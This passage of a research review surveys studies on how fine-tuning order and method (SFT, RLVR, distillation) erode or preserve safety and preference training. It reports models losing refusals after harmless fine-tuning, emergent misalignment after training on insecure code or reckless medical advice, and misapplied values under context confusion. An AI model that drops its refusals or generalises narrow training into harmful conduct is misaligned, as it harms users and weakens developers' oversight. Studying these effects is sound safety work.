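After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in part of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as before for refusals, but only 1.2 times as high for science questions. If the formula holds, a further step in the sharpest direction would do about eleven times as much damage to refusals as it would have before. But the researchers estimated sharpness from gradients on refusal answers, which tend to grow as refusals become less likely. Part of the increase could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

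A rival explanation is that safety declines because of a minority of training examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least. More than 52% of answers were still unsafe in every version of Llama tested, so filtering out the most conflicting examples would not have solved the problem.

### Specialising by imitation or by RL

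In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to specialise a model, SFT and RLVR, on mathematics and programming. They trained four Qwen and Llama instruct models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round refusals), truthfulness, sycophancy, bias, acceptance of human correction and instruction following.

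Across the two fields, behaviours moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. Testing four models on 15 behaviours gave 60 results for each method. Using a five-point margin, Elcock and colleagues classed 18 results as shifted after SFT and 3 after RLVR.

These averages measure change in either direction, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a less safe model. After SFT, 28 of the 60 results improved and 30 got worse. All three shifts after RLVR were in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up more facts. A developer who wants a predictable model would still prefer the method that changes its behaviour less.

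RLVR had several advantages in this comparison. It trained on the model's own answers, used a lower learning rate and included a small KL penalty. To see how much a penalty could do, the researchers added one to SFT:

loss = imitation loss + β × KL divergence from the starting model

On two of the models, raising the penalty weight β from 0 to 0.5 cut the average drift from 4.68 points to 2.29. It also undid some of the improvements, since the penalty discourages all change. The remaining drift was above RLVR's average, but that average covers all four models and broader measures, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Each combination of model, method and field had only one training run.

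RLVR does not always preserve refusals. JetBrains' Mellum 2 gave harmful answers more often after it. Unlike Elcock and colleagues' pipeline, Mellum 2's had no KL penalty, but it also had no preference stage and used different training data. An experiment that varied only the penalty would show whether it helps preserve refusals.

Elcock and colleagues' results also suggest that the routing account needs qualifying. They measured the distance between a model's average internal activity on contrasting prompts, such as those it should and should not refuse. SFT shrank this distance for refusals, and models whose distance changed more tended to change more in refusal behaviour (a correlation of 0.81). In a Qwen model trained on mathematics with a weak KL penalty, 87% of the original distance remained. Most of the distinction survived, as Guo and colleagues would expect, but fine-tuning had affected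 more than the final step.

### Stopping before the damage is done

Developers could also save checkpoints during specialisation and release one from before the model's behaviour got worse, but Elcock and colleagues doubt that this is enough with SFT. One Qwen model had already lost 7.4 points on IFEval at the first checkpoint of its mathematics training, and 11.8 by the end. Some other behaviours, including sycophancy, got worse early and then partly recovered, so an early checkpoint could be a worse choice than a later one.

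Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, are more optimistic, but they studied harmful data. They trained models on insecure code and looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Across all the models, seven runs produced emergent misalignment, and in five of them an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task without significant misalignment.

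Early stopping worked much less well for models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance without misalignment. The researchers suggest that bad medical advice is too similar to the test's questions about harm for a model to learn it without also becoming misaligned on those questions.

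Their definition of misalignment also limits what we can learn from the study about harmless training. They counted only the difference between each model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. This isolates the effect of the bad examples, but it also subtracts any damage done by ordinary coding data. A checkpoint they call safe might therefore have stopped refusing many harmful requests.

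For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints were not accessible, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A lower learning rate is also an easy precaution to try when fine-tuning on harmless data, but it would need to be tested separately there.

### Good behaviour in the wrong setting

A model can also behave badly because it applies a new lesson too widely. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained instruct models on advice that was sound in its own setting, such as that researchers should usually keep their data so others can check the results. Afterwards, the models were more likely to recommend that a mobile app keep its users' personal data.

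The team tested two Llama and two Qwen models on three such pairs of settings, with about 1,000 training examples for each pair. An AI judge scored the answers, and the table shows the range of misaligned answers across the four models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
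| Keeping and sharing research data or code | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

These rates show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. The team wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, and rewording them reduced the effect without eliminating it. There is also some evidence of the problem with ordinary data. The team picked 391 examples from Dolly that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on them produced more unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random Dolly examples.

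Bakman and colleagues trace the problem to similar questions having similar internal representations. When fine-tuning changes how the model represents the training questions, it changes the representations of related test questions in nearly the same way. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. Here the model is using what it has just learned, which is a different mechanism from a broken link to refusal.

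Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably prevent the privacy problem, but about 50 good answers to privacy questions brought its rate back to roughly where it began. Broad safety tests missed the problem because the damage was mostly confined to the matching subject. Developers therefore have to guess which settings a speciality could affect and test those directly.

### Whether earlier safety training still pays off

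Most of these studies lack a model that skipped the first stage. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, include one, which makes something like the four-version test possible. They trained Llama 2 base models on general conversations, either alone or mixed with about 7,700 examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. These are the percentages of unsafe answers:

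| | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no safety data | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 7B, full safety data | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| 13B, no safety data | 71.0 | 49.7 | 85.0 |
| 13B, full safety data | 9.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |

Safety training initially made both models about 60 points safer than the same models without it. After harmless fine-tuning, the difference shrank to between 12 and 32 points, but the models with safety training were still safer in every case. The safety training was supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, so a general preference stage might leave a larger or smaller difference.

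Hsiung and colleagues tested whether the choice of safety data affects how long safe behaviour lasts. They measured how similar the model's internal representations of the safety examples were to those of the later task, then trained on the most similar examples, the least similar or a random selection. Without extra protection during fine-tuning, the least similar set gave safer models than the most similar set in all eight comparisons on harmless tasks, by 3 to 10.3 points.

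They suggest that safety learned from examples close to the later task overfits and is easier to disturb. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade kept the prompts of different stages separate for a similar reason. But the number of examples mattered more here than their similarity to the later task. With no other protection, the full set beat every selection of 1,000 or 5,000 examples, and on the 13B model most of the smaller sets gave no advantage after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

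Using safety data in both stages worked best. On SAMSum, the 7B model gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time with no safety data in either stage. Adding safety examples only to the later stage reduced this to 17.7%, and using the full safety set only in the first stage reduced it to 29.7%. With both, the rate was 2.7%. In this case, earlier safety training made the later safety examples much more effective, even though its effect did not last well by itself.

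### Putting values in earlier

Teaching values before post-training might also make them last. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model to score pretraining text and trained the language model to predict text given its score. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. It also satisfied preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, in which the model first learns bad behaviour and then has to unlearn it. The result favours introducing preferences early, but it does not establish how well they survive later specialisation.

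*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing whether safe behaviour survives later training. It reports that, after identical post-training, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 9% for models pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI, compared with 34% for models pretrained on ordinary data. Extra text about badly behaved AI also lowered the rate, but by less, so some of the benefit may come from having more text about AI behaviour of any kind. The later training was also meant to improve behaviour, which is a much easier test than specialising in code or medicine.

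The benefit vanished in a smaller study with unrelated later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to show concern for animals. They compared documents such as institutional reports, of the kind a developer might add between pretraining and post-training, with questions and compassionate answers. A 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare gave these scores:

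| Unrelated SFT examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so their early lead can't be attributed to format alone. Despite the extra tokens, that lead disappeared after 5,000 ordinary examples. Animal-welfare documents also increased compassion towards people compared with documents about urban density, and this difference persisted after later SFT.

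Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from *Alignment Pretraining* because they added documents to an instruct model. That can't be the whole explanation, since SFT also greatly reduced compassion scores in another of their experiments, which started from the base model. The two papers also used different amounts of documents and added them at different points in training.

In the same experiment, RL with a reward model for general helpfulness, which had no instructions about animals, did not reduce the compassion scores. This is a small result on one model, but it suggests that a general preference stage can leave an earlier value intact where ordinary SFT weakens it.

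## Explanations for the effects and how they fit the evidence

The order of two training stages makes no difference if both use RL with a KL penalty and reach the best possible solution. In that ideal case, preference training followed by mathematics produces the same model as the reverse order. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, and researchers have proposed four main explanations for what happens when it does.

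### When order makes no difference

A stage of RL with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model at the start of the stage and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that π writes. Putting both terms under one average gives:

−β × average of log[π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

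The products π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1 over all the answers. Dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities and only adds a constant to the objective. What remains is −β times the KL divergence between π and those probabilities. A KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise, so the best model matches them exactly:

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β₁)

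The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales. If the next stage starts from π₁ and measures its penalty from there, the result is:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) × exp(r₂(y)/β₂) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂)

Swapping the stages only swaps two terms in a sum.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a mathematics question. Preference training gives a reward of 1 for clarity with β₁ = 0.91, which triples the weight of the clear answers. Mathematics training gives a reward of 1 for correctness with β₂ = 0.40, which multiplies the weight of the correct answers by about 12. The probabilities, in percent, are:

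| | Correct, rambling | Correct, clear | Wrong, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Preferences only | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| Preferences, then mathematics | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Mathematics only | 66.7 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Mathematics, then preferences | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The finished models are identical, but their scores fall by different amounts during the second stage of training. With preferences first, the share of clear answers falls from 87.5% to 60% during mathematics training. With mathematics first, accuracy falls only from 88.9% to 80% during preference training. Someone comparing the stages would conclude that the model forgets preferences much more readily than mathematics. Cai and colleagues reported this kind of asymmetry in their chat and mathematics experiments. Part of it could therefore arise even where order is harmless, but their two Llama models ended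 up far too different for that to explain all of it.

In the same example, mathematics training adds 55 points of accuracy after preference training and 48.9 points without it, a positive interaction of about 6 points. Yet mathematics training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 12 in both cases, so the interaction appears in percentage points but not in odds. Small interactions in percentage points are therefore poor evidence that one stage changed how well the model learns from another.

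Real training doesn't meet the conditions for this result, partly because runs stop long before they reach the ideal solution. Cai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for chat. With that coefficient, the ideal solution would multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 400 digits, for a one-point advantage in reward. They used no KL penalty in mathematics training, and neither did the RL stages of Olmo 3 and the first Nemotron-Cascade. Without a penalty, the objective rewards a model that always gives a rambling correct answer as much as one that always gives a clear correct answer, so it does nothing to preserve what the model learned in the preference stage.

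The formula also applies to one prompt at a time. A penalty measured on mathematics problems does not directly limit changes to how a model writes letters. The same weights produce both, so a change made for one kind of prompt affects the other, as shown by the conflicting gradients Cai and colleagues found. Order effects must come from departures from the formula's conditions: unfinished training, missing penalties, different prompts or the limits of the network.

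The formula doesn't apply to SFT. SFT trained to its optimum would reproduce the training answers whatever the model did before, erasing the effects of any earlier training on the SFT prompts. This is a reason to expect order to matter more when specialisation is by imitation.

### Why RL may forget less than imitation

When many solutions earn full reward, the training method determines which one the model reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy RL favours the solution closest to the starting model, because RL reinforces answers the model already gives and reinforces the common ones most often. In the three-answer example, the closest model that is always correct keeps the two correct answers in their original ratio, 75% to 25%, and has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. SFT on the clear correct answer alone also reaches perfect accuracy,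 but its divergence is 2.30.

The MIT team proved that RL reaches the solution closest to the starting model when rewards are either 0 or 1, but the proof relies on mathematical conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The team then compared RL with SFT in dozens of runs with different settings, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. RL used no KL penalty, so any tendency to stay close to the starting model came from the method itself. As the language models improved at their new tasks, RL left their average performance on six older tests nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing much more of the old ability, especially in mathematics.

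To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit that was odd or even to match. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. The best predictor was:

average over prompts from the new task of KL(π₀ ‖ π)

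Calculating this measure requires no data from the old task. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. That counts against the size of the weight changes being the main cause, which Yuan and colleagues suggested for SFT after RL. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

Two further tests support distance as a cause. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also compared four methods on chemistry questions and found that the methods' behaviour depended on whether the model had written the answers itself, not on whether it learned from wrong ones. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used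 correct and incorrect answers from other sources behaved like SFT.

The proof concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), but the best predictor of forgetting in the measurements was KL(π₀ ‖ π), which penalises the model heavily for abandoning answers it used to give. The two were almost equally good predictors on the digit task, but they can differ greatly in a language model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between distance and forgetting. RL again moved models less and caused less forgetting, but the correlation across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some of the difference may be noise, since the estimates of distance used only 100 examples.

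If distance drives forgetting, general preferences should survive RLVR better than they survive domain SFT, and they should fade as RLVR moves the model further from its starting point. Most of the evidence fits. Preference gains mostly survived later RL in Nemotron-Cascade, but disappeared in Olmo's 32B model after a long run and in Llama, which had a lot of mathematics to learn. RLVR can still cause substantial forgetting, even if it causes less than SFT. None of these three studies reported the distances, so the fit is only qualitative.

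The same account would explain how a preference stage could reduce later forgetting, as the *Tülu 3* results suggested, because RLVR would then need to change the model less. But Shenfeld and colleagues began all their language-model training from an instruct model, so they could not compare starting points. Their tests of earlier abilities covered knowledge, common sense, code and instruction following, but not whether people liked the answers or whether the model still refused harmful requests.

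### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues offer a less hopeful explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They argue that a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when anything disturbs it, because pretraining uses vastly more data than preference or safety training. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives a token probability p, a good code needs about −log₂ p bits to store it, so a better prediction means a shorter file. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Under the theorem, as l grows:

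dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to a constant factor. If there were 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new data would damage the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

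The theorem does not account for training order, because it describes a model that compresses all three datasets together. It can suggest that the effects of training on a small dataset are fragile, but it cannot show whether those of a preference stage would last longer if it came first or last. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers acknowledge they have not checked.

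In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in steps, saved a checkpoint after each step and collected answers from every checkpoint. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They conclude that moving a model back towards an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. But the two directions used different answers, and a lower loss could simply mean that the earlier checkpoint's answers were more predictable. Some gaps were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

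In a second experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started out better, but lost their advantage faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they take as a sign that the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. The first drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, this is a much harsher test than ordinary specialisation in code or medicine, because the second dataset taught the opposite of the first.

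If elasticity is the main cause, general preferences should fade quickly under almost any later training, and more preference training should not make them last. The evidence on refusals partly fits this prediction. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, refusals faded quickly, and a little extra safety training did not make them last. But ten safety examples restored them, which fits the routing account better than a strong pull towards pretraining. The models trained by Hsiung and colleagues also kept part of their safety advantage.

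Elasticity also does not account for the training method, which made a large difference in the comparisons between SFT and RLVR. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) partly addresses this by applying elasticity to individual training examples. It proposes that a model reverts most when a training answer differs greatly from what the aligned model would have written. This brings elasticity close to the explanation in *RL's Razor*, since on-policy training rarely uses such answers.

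### Entropy and exploration

Forgetting concerns what a later stage destroys. Entropy might explain why an earlier stage makes later RL more or less effective.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how quickly the learning signal disappears in GRPO. If a model solves a problem with probability p and writes g answers, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average variance of the rewards within a group is:

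p × (1 − p) × (g − 1) / g

With eight answers per group and a success rate of 8.3%, half of all groups contain only failures, and the model learns nothing from them. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups contain only failures. At 40%, fewer than 2% of groups are all failures or all successes.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes, and gave every version the same 400 steps of GRPO. Longer SFT raised the model's success rate before RL from 15.1% to 18.7% and lowered its entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. But the best score it reached during RL, measured as the chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts, fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. The checkpoint that scored highest before RL was therefore the worst starting point for it. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO did not fix this.

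The same experiment on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such reversal. Longer SFT cut the model's entropy from 0.399 to 0.185, yet every version peaked between 86% and 89%. The model already solved at least 35% of the problems in a single attempt, so RL always had successes to learn from. The comparison suggests that low entropy is most harmful when success is also rare.

The Qwen result is also less dramatic when models are scored on 128 answers per problem. In Aphale and Liu's test, the version with the least SFT scored 59.7% after RL and the version with the most scored 55.3%, and all five versions did worse than before RL. Their entropy measure covers only the first token after the prompt, so it is a limited guide to how many different solutions a model might produce.

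*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a result more favourable to the entropy account. Its modified form of SFT left Qwen and Llama instruct models with higher entropy, and in later RL they improved faster and finished ahead of models that had ordinary SFT. The modified training could also have helped in other ways.

For preference training, the prediction depends on how the training affects entropy. Cai and colleagues saw entropy rise during chat training and suggested that this helped their chat-first models explore in mathematics. However, the chat stage had a KL penalty and the mathematics stage did not, which complicates that explanation because a penalty tends to preserve entropy whatever the subject. The benefit was also hard to find in the final mathematics scores.

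Olmo 3 is harder still to reconcile with the simple account. DPO lowered the entropy of Ettinger and colleagues' model, but raised its pass@k on AIME, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For independent attempts at a problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If training raises the chance of success on a single attempt from 1% to 5%, the chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts rises from about 28% to 81%. Entropy can fall at the same time if the model has stopped trying many hopeless approaches. Varied attempts only help RL when some of them are correct. Olmo's smaller gains from RLVR in mathematics and coding after DPO therefore don't show that the model had lost the ability to explore.

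*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, a September 2026 study led by Salesforce, provides similar evidence from a comparison of distilled and SFT starting points. The two groups began RLVR with overlapping ranges of entropy, but after 260 steps the distilled models scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT models between 33.4% and 36.8%. Some SFT checkpoints started with higher entropy than distilled ones and still scored lower.

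The distilled models' entropy fell as their accuracy rose, whereas the SFT models kept most of their entropy and improved little. One possible reason is that distillation had trained the model on its own answers, so its remaining uncertainty was between approaches it could carry out. Likewise, in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, a distilled model's higher entropy before RL did not lead to a better result afterwards. A developer choosing between checkpoints would learn more from how often each one solves the training problems in several attempts than from entropy alone.

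### When a better score makes a worse starting point

The highest-scoring checkpoint, which developers usually pass on to the next stage, is not always the one that learns best later. In the Salesforce study, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with RLVR until it scored 38.5%, then distilled it on-policy from a 14B teacher that scored about 42%. The student's score fell to 28.4%. A student distilled directly from the base model finished at 29.2%, so the RLVR stage produced a large early lead but a slightly lower final score.

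The student kept becoming more like its teacher, as measured by the KL divergence between them, even as its accuracy dropped. This could happen because distillation rewards agreement on each token whether or not the final answer is correct. Before distillation, the researchers measured the share of the student's tokens to which the teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did. That share differed sharply between students that later improved and those that got worse. The likely explanation is that RLVR had taught the student its own ways of reaching correct answers, and the teacher's scores discouraged them without providing a complete replacement.

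A short round of SFT on the teacher's correct answers worked much better, even though it improved the student less at first. Students that had 75 to 150 steps of SFT reached about 35% after distillation, and more SFT helped little. The choice of teacher also matters. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, distillation after RL restored lost mathematics skill, but the teachers were earlier or specialised versions of the same model, so they probably solved problems more like the student did.

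High scores before RL can also be misleading. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that short, easy SFT examples raised scores quickly but often led to worse results after RL than examples of varied length. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score before RL kept improving through four passes over the SFT data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k with many attempts were better predictors of the results after RL. A rising loss on held-out examples suggests that the model is memorising, even while its test scores improve.

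Pass@k is also not always a reliable guide to how a model will perform after RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tried a range of SFT methods on logic puzzles and gave each resulting model the same RL. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method with the best score before RL had the worst score afterwards. Ranking the methods by pass@k before RL did not always predict their order afterwards either.

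Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SFT answers that the model would never write itself. Suppose an example starts with a step that the model might take, but continues in a way it almost never would. SFT makes the first step more likely. During RL, the model takes that step and then has no idea how to follow it up. Their remedy gives each token a weight based on the rest of the answer:

weight of a token = model's probability for the rest of the answer / source's probability for the rest of the answer

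If the source would continue that way 72% of the time and the model only 9%, the token gets a weight of 0.125. This correction raised the Qwen3 model's puzzle score after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%. Models prepared this way also changed less during RL, which fits the idea that good preparation reduces how much a model still has to change.

These results suggest that on-policy RLHF should prepare a model for RLVR better than DPO on answers from other models, but this remains untested. Within preference training, the Olmo Instruct model trained on length-filtered pairs is still the clearest case of a lower-scoring starting point leading to a better final model.

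Among the distilled checkpoints in the Salesforce study, the one with the highest accuracy before RLVR also had the highest after it, at 43.1%. Checkpoints from later in the distillation, which had already got worse, finished between 38.5% and 40.8%, so a lower starting score was not an advantage in itself. Accuracy before RLVR was a useful guide for comparing checkpoints from the same run, but not for comparing models trained in different ways. To choose between a preference-trained model and one without that stage, a developer would need to give both a short trial of the later training.
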